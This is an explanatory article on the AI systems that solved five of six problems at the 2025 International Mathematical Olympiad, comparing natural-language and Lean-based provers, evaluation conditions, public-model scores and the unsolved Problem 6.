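# What the 2025 AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad showed about general reasoning

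## What was tested at IMO 2025, and what did each AI system score?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone on six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Harmonic and ByteDance each announced results from AI systems on that year's problems, and all four eventually solved the same five. OpenAI and DeepMind used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose, while Harmonic's and ByteDance's systems wrote proofs as computer code. People still disagree about whether the results showed a general ability to reason or a narrower gain in one kind of mathematics. Much of that disagreement depends on what each system did and under what conditions.

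### The contest

The 2025 contest took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast, with exams on 15 and 16 July. Contestants had four and a half hours each day to solve three problems. A complete solution to each of the six problems earns 7 points, so the maximum score is 42. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, says that markers give partial credit sparingly and that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point.

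Problem 1, for example, involved a triangular grid of points and n straight lines that together pass through every point. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and contestants had to find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for any size of grid, and the hard part is proving that no other number is possible. ByteDance's system at first gave a correct construction but no full proof, and scored 2 points out of 7.

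The human markers are called coordinators. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, describes the procedure on his blog (vEnhance, 2025). The organisers fix a marking scheme for each problem before the exam. Coordinators and the leader of each national team then read the students' scripts separately and meet to agree on a score.

The IMO's *Results* page lists 630 contestants from 110 countries and 72 gold medals for 2025, though some secondary reports give 67 golds. A gold medal required at least 35 points, a silver 28 and a bronze 19. AFP's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* (2025) reports that five contestants got full marks.

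A score of 35 normally means five perfect solutions and nothing on the sixth problem, and one point fewer would have meant silver. The gold cutoff depends on the human contestants' scores, so it changes from year to year. Four complete solutions, worth 28 points, were enough for gold in 2015, 2017 and 2021 but would only just have earned silver in 2025. The list of problems an AI system solved is a more useful measure of its performance than the colour of its medal.

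### Two ways to write a proof

A natural-language proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a human or a model must read it to judge it. For example, this one proves that the sum of two even numbers is even: "Let a and b be even. Then a = 2m and b = 2n for some integers m and n, so a + b = 2(m + n), which is even."

A formal proof makes the same argument in a computer language, so that a program can check every step. Harmonic and ByteDance used the proof-checking language Lean, in which the claim and its proof might look like this:

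```
theorem even_sum (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ m : Int, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n : Int, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : Int, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the claim (the symbol ∃ means "there exists"). The two `obtain` lines name m and n. The last line gives m + n as the required k and uses `omega`, a routine for whole-number equations, to do the arithmetic. If that line gave m instead, Lean would reject the proof.

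This strictness is very useful for an olympiad problem. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) gives an example from the work of Harmonic's own system on Problem 4. An informal draft used "decreasing" for sequences that always fall, sequences that never rise and sequences that fall at some point. A tired marker could miss this inconsistency, but the system had to fix it before the proof would pass Lean's check.

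Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, but not that the statement matches the problem on the exam paper. The result therefore depends partly on an accurate translation of the problem. Lean also has weak support for olympiad geometry, so both companies used separate geometry programs for Problem 2.

Most commentators rate the problems' difficulty using MOHS, Chen's subjective scale on which 5 is very easy and 50 is brutal. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists his ratings for the 2025 problems, in order, as 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. All the systems solved the first five problems and none solved the sixth. The scale measures difficulty for people, and *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance Seed AI4Math, 2025) warns that it may not match difficulty for a model writing Lean. ByteDance's results support this, since the geometry problem, rated 20, took its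 program two seconds, while Problem 1, rated 5, was the last one its system finished.

### From 28 points to 35

The baseline for the 2025 results is AI performance at the 2024 IMO. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported 28 points, one short of gold, for two specialised systems, AlphaProof, which wrote Lean proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose the problems, marked the solutions under IMO rules.

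That test differed from a student's exam in two ways. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others.

DeepMind made neither departure in 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of the company's Gemini language model that read the official problem statements and wrote prose proofs within the 4.5-hour limit. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei described similar conditions, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Harmonic and ByteDance stayed closer to the 2024 set-up, using human translators and Lean.

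| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Harmonic | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Unreleased reasoning model | Advanced Gemini Deep Think | Aristotle | Seed Prover |
| Score | 35/42 | 35/42 | Problems 1–5 solved; no human marks | 30/42 at the deadline (2, 7, 7, 7, 7, 0); Problem 1 solved later |
| Form of proof | Natural language | Natural language | Lean, plus a geometry solver | Lean, plus a geometry solver |
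| Time used | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Within the 4.5-hour limit | No figure given with the results | Three days, then four more for Problem 1 |
| Who translated the problems | Nobody | Nobody | Harmonic's team | Human experts |
| Who graded | Three former IMO medallists, who had to agree | IMO coordinators | Proof-checking software | The IMO certified the 30 points; Lean checked the later proof |
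| What the company published | Proofs | Proofs | Formal proofs and a technical report | Formal proofs and a technical report |
| Source | Willison | Luong and Lockhart | *Aristotle* | ByteDance Seed (2025) |

ByteDance's Seed Prover also solved five of the six problems, but its certified result was a silver. By the IMO's 18 July submission deadline, it had complete solutions only to Problems 2 to 5, and it needed four more days of search for Problem 1. ByteDance Seed reports that Problem 5 took a day and Problems 3 and 4 took three days each, so the system would have scored much lower than 30 under exam timing. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that a successor, announced in December 2025, proved the same five problems within 16.5 hours, though by then solutions had been public for months.

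Harmonic itself converted Aristotle's results into a "gold medal". Nobody marked the proofs out of 7, and Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* presents the lack of marking as an advantage because software had already verified every step. That verification is stronger evidence that the proofs are correct than a panel's opinion, but it doesn't show how Aristotle would have done under the contest's time limit.

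*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by someone who attended, points out that the exam's content changes so much from year to year that a clean comparison of AI models is nearly impossible. DeepMind scored seven more points in 2025 than in 2024, but on different problems. The firmer sign of progress is that its system no longer needed people to translate the problems or days of computing to solve them.

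### What outsiders could not check

In DeepMind's announcement, IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points and praised the solutions as clear and precise. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, he also told reporters that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", which covered the amount of computing, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He therefore vouched for the text of the proofs but not for how they were produced, and DeepMind's own page carries a note to the same effect.

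The marking also drew complaints. Luong and Lockhart write that coordinators graded Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as students' scripts. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* urges scepticism about claims of this kind. The coordinator saw company representatives at the closing party carrying laptops and asking markers to assess proofs on the spot, without the usual consultation between coordinators and team leaders. The post does not name the companies, so it may not describe what DeepMind did. OpenAI did not use the IMO's markers, and critics faulted it for announcing its score just after the closing ceremony, before the companies that had agreed with the organisers to wait.

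Little of this matters much for judging whether the proofs are correct, because they are public. One reader, commenting under the coordinator's post, went through OpenAI's and Google's answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 and found them wordy but expected full marks for all of them. Epoch AI reported no logical gaps in the five solutions.

The conditions of the test are a harder matter. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, set out the problem with a thought experiment about a team of students and its leader. Suppose the leader:

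- gives the students days for each question, or a machine that speeds up time for them;
- rewrites the questions in a more convenient form;
- allows calculators, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet;
- lets all six work together on one problem;
- steers them towards promising approaches;
- submits only the best of their six answers;
- quietly withdraws the team if no answer is good enough.

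The students would still write the solutions themselves, but Tao argued that a team that could not reliably win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these altered rules. He did not single out any company, and he declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been disclosed beforehand.

Several of Tao's changes match what the developers did. ByteDance took days, and both it and Harmonic rewrote the questions and relied on a proof assistant. DeepMind's model explored several solutions in parallel, and its instructions included general tips for IMO problems. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement how many attempts its model made at each problem or how the company chose among them. The time limit also means less for a machine than for a student, because a company can run many processors during the same four and a half hours, which has the effect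 of Tao's time machine. A company that did badly could withdraw quietly, whereas a student's zero is published, so nobody outside the companies knows how many tried.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted that Tao's objections were valid but thought they mattered mainly for ranking AI systems against each other. He argued that almost any high-school student given all of these advantages, except proof assistants, internet searches and hints that give away the first step, would still almost always score zero. That seems right, since extra time and picking among answers don't help someone who can't write a proof at all, so the systems must have been able to produce these arguments somehow. But his reply assumes that the language models had no outside tools or internet access, and we have only the companies' word for that. It also tells us less about how general the ability was, since a model that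 needed many attempts and tailored advice would be weaker evidence of general ability than one that needed neither.

The word "gold" thus combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the proofs are correct, whether the ability was new, and whether it extends beyond olympiad mathematics. The proofs are correct, and anyone with the training can check them. Whether the ability was new depends on what AI systems could already do in the spring of 2025, and Epoch AI argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones machines had solved before. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 had a MOHS rating of 40, while the hardest one solved in 2025 had a rating of 25. Wei told Scientific American that OpenAI had chosen general-purpose methods in the hope that they would also work in other fields. Whether they would was still unknown in July 2025, and five olympiad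 proofs could not test it.

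## Did the natural-language results show more general reasoning than the formal provers did?

The natural-language results showed somewhat more general reasoning than the formal provers did, though by a smaller margin than OpenAI's announcement suggested. A formal prover can work only on problems that can be stated in a formal language, while a language model can at least attempt questions about law or medicine. But a system that writes ordinary English may still be good only at contest mathematics. The case for general reasoning therefore depends on how the companies trained their models and what the models did afterward.

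### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's case started from a weakness of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model's good outputs so that it produces more of them. Wei built the IMO model with two colleagues, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. They explained their reasoning in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) and in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. It runs roughly as follows:

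1. Reasoning models had improved fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check. Every answer on the AIME, an American school contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999.
2. A program can't mark an olympiad proof in that way. The proof may run to several pages, and an expert may need hours to grade it.
3. To train a model to write such proofs, OpenAI needed a way to reward outputs that have no answer key.
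4. Most of the work people want from AI has no answer key either. A report can be mostly right with a few errors, or right but badly written.
5. Methods that work for proofs should therefore help with that work too.

The last step is the weakest. A task can be hard to check because checking takes a long time, or because experts disagree about what a good result looks like. Proofs take a long time to check, but experts nearly always agree on them. Wei told Scientific American that this was part of the appeal of mathematics, since readers can reach a consensus on a proof more easily than on a poem. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* goes further and counts the IMO among the verifiable tasks. It cites Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, who argues that AI most easily automates tasks that people can verify. Five good proofs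 were evidence that OpenAI could train a model on work that is slow to mark, but much weaker evidence about work that has no agreed standard.

Both companies also prepared their models with specialized mathematical data. Luong and Lockhart write that, besides the IMO tips in its instructions, DeepMind's version of Gemini had extra training on theorem-proving data and a curated collection of high-quality solutions. They thank 50 experts for supplying data and evaluations. Brown wrote that OpenAI had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data, which it would also use in later models.

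Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said the company had done very little work specific to the IMO. That is compatible with Brown's statement, because a team can work a lot on mathematics without doing much for one contest. "General-purpose" described OpenAI's training methods, which Brown contrasted with his earlier work on poker and the board game Diplomacy, where researchers spent years on systems that could each play only one game.

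### How the formal provers worked

Harmonic's Aristotle looks like the opposite of a general-purpose model, because outside geometry its final output has to pass Lean's check. Much of the work before that happens in English. *Aristotle* describes this loop:

1. A language model writes an informal proof.
2. The model breaks the proof into lemmas, which are intermediate results with short proofs of their own.
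3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean and corrects the ones that Lean rejects.
4. A search program tries to prove each lemma and then the main theorem.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, the model receives the list of lemmas, each marked as proved or unproved, and adds new ones.

The search program works a little like a chess program. A position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a fragment of Lean code. A model with more than 200 billion parameters proposes moves and estimates how promising each position is. One move can leave several goals that all need proofs, so the program picks the most promising move and then works on the hardest goal left by that move. It merges positions that differ only superficially, which turns the tree of possible moves into a graph. It also tries to disprove each goal so it can abandon false ones.

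Harmonic also used test-time training, in which the system retrained its model on its failed attempts at a problem and then tried again. The model could therefore have had a lot of practice on a hard problem before solving it. For geometry, Harmonic used a separate program called Yuclid, which applies geometric rules and algebra to a diagram until it reaches the desired conclusion.

ByteDance's system writes a whole Lean proof at once and then revises it in response to Lean's error messages. *Seed-Prover* describes three levels of effort:

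- **Light:** The system revises each attempt up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two. It proved one 2022 IMO problem this way that had otherwise taken 8,192 separate attempts.
- **Medium:** The system also runs the light procedure on difficult lemmas within the proof. This was enough for Problem 5 in 2025.
- **Heavy:** The system starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, such as "this function never takes the same value twice", and tries to prove or disprove each one. Successes go into a pool of lemmas, which holds several thousand facts after a few days. The system then uses a few hundred of the best ones in the main proof. Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed this setting.

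Besides human translators, both provers needed other language models to generate candidate answers before they could start. For example, the task in Problem 3 is to find the smallest constant that satisfies a certain condition. The Lean theorem has to include that constant, which is 4, before a prover can start the proof. Harmonic got candidate answers from a language model with basic mathematical programming tools, and ByteDance got them from a reasoning model called Seed1.6-Thinking.

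OpenAI's and DeepMind's models had to interpret the question, find the answer and prove it. This difference from the formal provers was the best evidence in the July results for the claim that the natural-language systems were more general.

### The error on Problem 4

Harmonic's solution to Problem 4 shows how much informal reasoning a formal prover can do and what the formal check adds. In this problem, each number in a sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous number, where a proper divisor is any divisor except the number itself. Contestants had to find every starting number for which the sequence never ends. Starting from 72 gives 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and 78 gives 39 + 26 + 13 = 78, so the sequence stays at 78. Starting from 15 gives 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, but 9 has only two proper divisors, so the sequence stops.

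Aristotle's informal draft used "decreasing" inconsistently and, as written, made two errors in a case where the next number is smaller than the current one. The first was to conclude that the sequence would be strictly decreasing from then on, but one fall doesn't guarantee another. The second was to conclude that an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers can strictly decrease only if it eventually becomes constant. A strictly decreasing sequence never becomes constant, and positive whole numbers can't fall forever, so the draft should have reached a contradiction.

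A sound argument has to show that once the sequence enters the case where each number is smaller than the last, it stays in that case. Odd numbers are an easy example. Every divisor of an odd number is odd, so the next number, a sum of three such divisors, is also odd. The three largest proper divisors of an odd number N are at most N/3, N/5 and N/7, which add up to less than N. Each odd number is therefore followed by a smaller odd number, and the sequence has to stop. Aristotle kept the draft's main ideas and filled in the missing steps while formalising it.

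A language model without Lean has to avoid or catch such mistakes on its own. OpenAI's and DeepMind's models did this on five problems, which suggests that training had taught them to do some of this checking. But the main ideas for Aristotle's proof were already in its English draft, so the two kinds of system differ only in degree.

Aristotle's search model also reasons in English before each Lean step and leaves English comments in its code. Harmonic had to force the model to write the comments at first, but later in training the reward for finding proofs was enough to keep it writing them, which is good evidence that the English was helping.

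The formal provers had also done more than contest problems. During training, Aristotle proved several theorems that were missing from Lean's library and found four false exercises in Tao's textbook on real analysis. Seed-Prover proved 81.8% of the statements in MiniCTX-v2, a test based on real formalisation projects, while OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini model proved 44.3%. In July 2025 OpenAI had published only its model's olympiad proofs. The public evidence of success on different kinds of problems was therefore soon stronger for the formal provers, though all of it was within mathematics.

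### Undisclosed methods and odd prose

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to the claim of generality. Neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones, so Marcus and Davis saw little reason to assume that the unknown techniques would work on other kinds of problem. The objection is fair, since OpenAI's argument relies on a training method that outsiders couldn't examine. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown said that the system ran many computations in parallel and had "a multi-agent component", but that the team probably couldn't go into much detail.

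Marcus and Davis also found OpenAI's proofs strangely written. DeepMind's could have gone into a textbook with little editing, while OpenAI's read like a talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. On Problem 2, DeepMind's model gave a classical geometry proof and OpenAI's produced more than 300 lines of algebra. Marcus and Davis took the style as a strong sign that OpenAI's system was not simply a standard language model, so they doubted it would be as widely useful as one.

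Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same prose. He thought it made OpenAI's claim of a new method more believable, though he conceded that heavy training might have made the model somewhat less general.

Both readings probably make too much of the style. Wei admitted that it was "a little atrocious" and said his small team hadn't put much effort into readability. According to Brown, ChatGPT could make the proofs more readable while keeping them correct, but the team posted the originals for transparency. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported similar problems with R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it readable examples. If this kind of training often produces odd prose, the style is weak evidence of whether the model's ability extends to other subjects.

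### The case for machine-checked proofs

Some mathematicians care less about how general a system is than about whether they can trust its proofs. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University makes this case in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. In her experience, chatbots tend to be right about standard topics but subtly wrong about research-level ones. Every model she asked about one question in her field, infinite-dimensional category theory, made the same false assumption.

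Riehl imagines receiving a proof from a stranger. She might spend hours on it before she knew whether it was brilliant or nonsense if it were in ordinary prose, but with a proof in Lean she would only have to understand the statement of the theorem, because Lean would have checked the proof. She wants proofs from AI to come with the same guarantee.

Harmonic's team argues that a complicated natural-language proof can be almost as hard for a person to verify as to create. Lean also helps with training, because it gives a fast and reliable reward in many areas of mathematics. Wei answered that people can use informal reasoning on much more of the world than they can formalise. Both points are right. Lean makes a mathematical result more trustworthy, but it can't help with a task that nobody knows how to formalise. Brown himself expected that a general model combined with a formal system could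 do better than the general model alone.

### Did the ability carry over to other subjects?

OpenAI soon tried its IMO model on programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the company's system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system combined several general-purpose models. Brown said the best of them was the IMO model, which OpenAI had not modified for the contest. A year earlier, the company had used a heavily tuned model with many handmade additions and finished around the middle of the field.

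This is good evidence that the IMO model could do more than write olympiad proofs. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's larger argument, because judges can easily check a program by running it on test cases. The model may also have learned programming separately, in which case its training on proofs contributed little.

Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's account of the September 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, a university competition in which its models solved all 12 problems. GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, solved 11, and an experimental reasoning model solved the hardest one on the ninth submission. Hsu had told Scientific American that GPT-5 did not have the capabilities behind the IMO result, so most of this success reflects the general progress of reasoning models more than the new method. The models could also run their code before submitting it, whereas the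 IMO model had no tools.

Further evidence is that the reinforcement learning system behind the IMO model also helped train two other models, according to Tworek in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. One took second place in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours, and the other ran ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The Decoder (2025) adds that ChatGPT agent used an earlier version with an older base model.

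OpenAI was clearly using its methods widely, as Brown had said. But that doesn't show that learning to write proofs made the agent better. A stronger test would compare versions of a model with and without the proof training on a task such as writing a long report. None of these statements included such a comparison. Tworek later said that the improved version planned for release would fix only some of the limitations of language models.

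### A published way to train on proofs

Press reports later described OpenAI's technique as a "universal verifier", in which one model researches and grades another model's answers, but they gave few technical details. DeepSeek published a broadly similar method in November 2025, which shows how a company can reward proofs without using Lean.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with 17,503 contest problems. Experts scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal flaws, and the researchers trained a verifier model to predict those scores. The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score but list errors that did not exist, so the researchers trained a second model to check the listed errors. With feedback from the second model, which also scored the verifier's critiques, their average quality rose from 0.85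 to 0.96.

They then trained a third model to write proofs and to grade its own work. Its reward, for an answer in the right format, was:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the self-critique

The verifier supplies the proof score, and the accuracy is 1 minus the gap between that score and the model's own grade. A correct proof with an accurate and well-argued self-assessment earns the full reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits and correctly explains the flaws, and 0 if the model grades it as perfect. In the last two rounds of training, automatic grading replaced the human experts entirely.

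DeepSeek's model solved the same five IMO 2025 problems, though by then solutions had been public for months. It also used a lot of test-time compute, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, checking each proof 64 times and revising the best for up to 16 rounds.

This result supports the middle part of OpenAI's argument by showing that reinforcement learning can work on proofs that no program can check. It also shows why natural-language proofs are not enough to establish generality. DeepSeek built this model specifically to prove theorems and trained its graders on contest problems, which makes it about as specialised as Aristotle. Shao and colleagues tested the recipe only on mathematics, and to use it for legal advice, a company would need lawyers who agreed on how to score the answers and a verifier that could learn their standards.

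OpenAI turned down an invitation to a Lean version of the 2025 IMO because it wanted to concentrate on general reasoning in natural language, but by October 2026 it was using both natural-language and formal proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released a large set of research results from an internal model, together with Lean formalisations. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 results, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

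## What do the public models' low scores and the unsolved Problem 6 show?

The low scores show that the usual ways of running a public model drew out little of its mathematical ability, but they are much weaker evidence of how much ability it had. Within days of the contest, two researchers got proofs of five problems from a model that had scored below bronze in another team's test. The failure to solve Problem 6 shows that the systems of July 2025 had a limit, but one very hard problem isn't enough to locate it.

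### MathArena's test

MathArena is a project at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, that tests language models on new contests as soon as the problems appear. This guards against contamination, which is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, where many models scored 10 to 20% higher than their results on the 2025 AIME would suggest.

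Their IMO test worked like this:

1. A model writes 32 proofs for one problem.
2. The proofs meet in pairs in a knockout tournament, with the same model judging each match. The winner becomes the model's answer.
3. The team repeats this until it has four answers to each problem.
4. Two human judges mark each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it.

These are the average scores, with 7 points available for each problem:

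| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

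A bronze medal took 19 points. GPT-5 fell short even though OpenAI released it after the contest.

The same models did very well on contests that ask only for a final answer, but those scores were a poor guide to whether they could write a proof. Grok 4 averaged 90.4% on four of those contests, yet many of its IMO attempts gave an answer with almost no argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that don't exist when it couldn't find a proof.

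Even these totals are higher than the models' ordinary output would have earned. One judge looked at some of the raw proofs from before the tournament and estimated that without selection the scores would have fallen below 10%, or about 4 points. The judge also noticed that some rejected proofs read more coherently than the winners but contained more factual errors. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests the models selected proofs more for substance than for polish.

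This kind of best-of-n selection helps a lot even when most of a model's proofs are wrong. If only 5% of its proofs of some problem are correct, the chance that 32 independent attempts include at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The result also depends heavily on the judging. If only one proof is correct, it has to win five matches in a row, and with a judge that gets each match right 90% of the time, it will win all five only 59% of the time.

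### Repairing proofs instead of choosing among them

A tournament can't improve a proof that is nearly right. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, built a procedure that can. It uses one public model in several roles:

1. **Solve.** The model writes a number of first attempts. The prompt demands rigour and asks for an honest partial result if the model has no complete proof.
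2. **Improve.** The model reviews and extends its own work.
3. **Verify.** With a new prompt, the model acts as an examiner and lists the faults in the proof without fixing them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs more support.
4. **Check the report.** The model reviews the list of faults and removes mistaken complaints.
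5. **Correct.** The model revises the proof using the list, and the proof goes back to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** A proof has to pass the examiner five times. The procedure discards one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

Step 2 gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a second allowance of thinking tokens (pieces of words). The model could use at most 32,768 for thinking before it answered, and even a trivial fact could take a few thousand, so it nearly always ran out on IMO problems.

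With this loop Gemini solved Problems 1 to 5, but in the first two versions of the paper it had hints for two of them. Huang and Yang had added "Let us try to solve the problem by induction" to Problem 1 and a similar sentence suggesting analytic geometry to Problem 2. They argued correctly that any thorough search would try these standard techniques, but choosing the right technique is a large part of solving an olympiad problem, and such hints would help a contestant. For the third version they deleted the two sentences and changed nothing else, and Gemini still solved both problems, though it needed more computation. In the fourth version they reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved the same five problems without hints.

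MathArena then ran the published code on a different contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. Gemini scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it, which would have ranked 3rd and 92nd among 434 contestants. This is better evidence than the IMO result because other people ran the test, and Huang and Yang could not have known the problems when they designed the loop.

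The loop is a form of what researchers call elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Its prompts contain general advice about rigour but no mathematics specific to the problem, so the ideas in the hint-free proofs must have come from the models. MathArena's 13.3 points for Gemini were therefore a lower bound on its ability. The low score still accurately reflected what people could expect that month if they simply typed an olympiad problem into a chatbot and asked for a proof.

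Extra test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, explains part of the difference but not all of it. MathArena's tournament also used a lot, which Epoch AI estimates at 10 to 100 times the usual amount. How a procedure uses the compute seems to matter too. Thirty-two separate attempts each run out of thinking tokens at about the same point, while a loop can continue from where the last attempt stopped. A cleaner comparison would give both methods the same amount of compute.

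If a publicly available model could solve the same five problems with a few pages of prompts, the gold medals alone are not much evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind needed new training methods.

### Burnham's case that the contest taught us little

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's article on the results, thinks the problems gave AI systems almost no chance to show anything new. An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but no 2025 problem was rated between 25 and 50 on the MOHS difficulty scale. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below.

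AI systems had already solved problems in the missing range. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the 2025 US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Solving a problem rated 25 therefore added little, and failing one rated 50 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Burnham's standard predates the scores. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published before the contest, had already distinguished results that would be informative from those that would generate hype.

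He also looked at the problems themselves and found that the obvious approach solves most of them. Problem 3, the hardest of the five, is about functions for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive whole numbers a and b. Setting a and b to n immediately shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Substituting prime numbers then gives most of the rest of the solution.

Problem 1, about covering a triangular grid of points with n lines, was the easiest for people but awkward for machines. Evan Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025) gives a short argument. With n points to a side, the triangle has 3(n − 1) points on its edge. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. That is too few when n is 4 or more, so one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle. Repeating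 this reduces the problem to n = 3, which is small enough to check by hand.

Burnham found that OpenAI's and Google's models needed paragraphs of algebra to reduce the problem to a smaller triangle, which he attributed to weak spatial intuition. However, a commenter under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* thought OpenAI's answer to Problem 1 was very human and Google's was less intuitive but neater.

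Burnham's argument about difficulty seems right for the hardest problem solved. But a system that can solve a very hard problem may still be unreliable. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty but failed both combinatorics problems on the same exam. Burnham himself concedes that the real accomplishment in 2025 was reliability, since the experimental models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five of them.

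Solving all five problems suggests high reliability on each. A model with a 50% chance on each problem would solve all five about 3% of the time. To have even odds of solving all five, it would need a success rate of about 87% on each. Some of that reliability may have come from choosing among many unseen attempts, but someone who has to rely on the proof benefits either way.

### Problem 6

In Problem 6, Matilda places rectangular tiles without overlaps on a 2025 by 2025 grid of unit squares, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. The task is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

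A 4 by 4 grid shows what makes it hard. The natural idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered. In these pictures a dot is an uncovered square and each letter is one tile:

```
Diagonal: 6 tiles      Pinwheel: 5 tiles

. A A A                A . B B
D . B B                A C C .
D E . C                . C C D
D E F .                E E . D
```

With the diagonal uncovered, the minimum is six tiles. Any rectangle that contains two of the six squares just above or below the diagonal also contains a diagonal square, so each of the six needs its own tile. The pinwheel uses one fewer tile because its uncovered squares are placed so that a larger tile fits in the middle.

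On the full grid, the diagonal layout takes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048 tiles. The true minimum, according to Chen, is 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3 = 2112, little more than half as many. (45 is the square root of 2025, and the same formula gives 4 + 2 × 2 − 3 = 5 for the small grid.)

Finding the pinwheel is not enough to solve Problem 6. The blog post *IMO 2025 Q6* describes how its author first thought the diagonal arrangement was optimal, then found the pinwheel, but got the wrong answer by nesting copies of it inside one another. On a 16 by 16 grid, nesting takes 25 tiles, while the formula gives 21.

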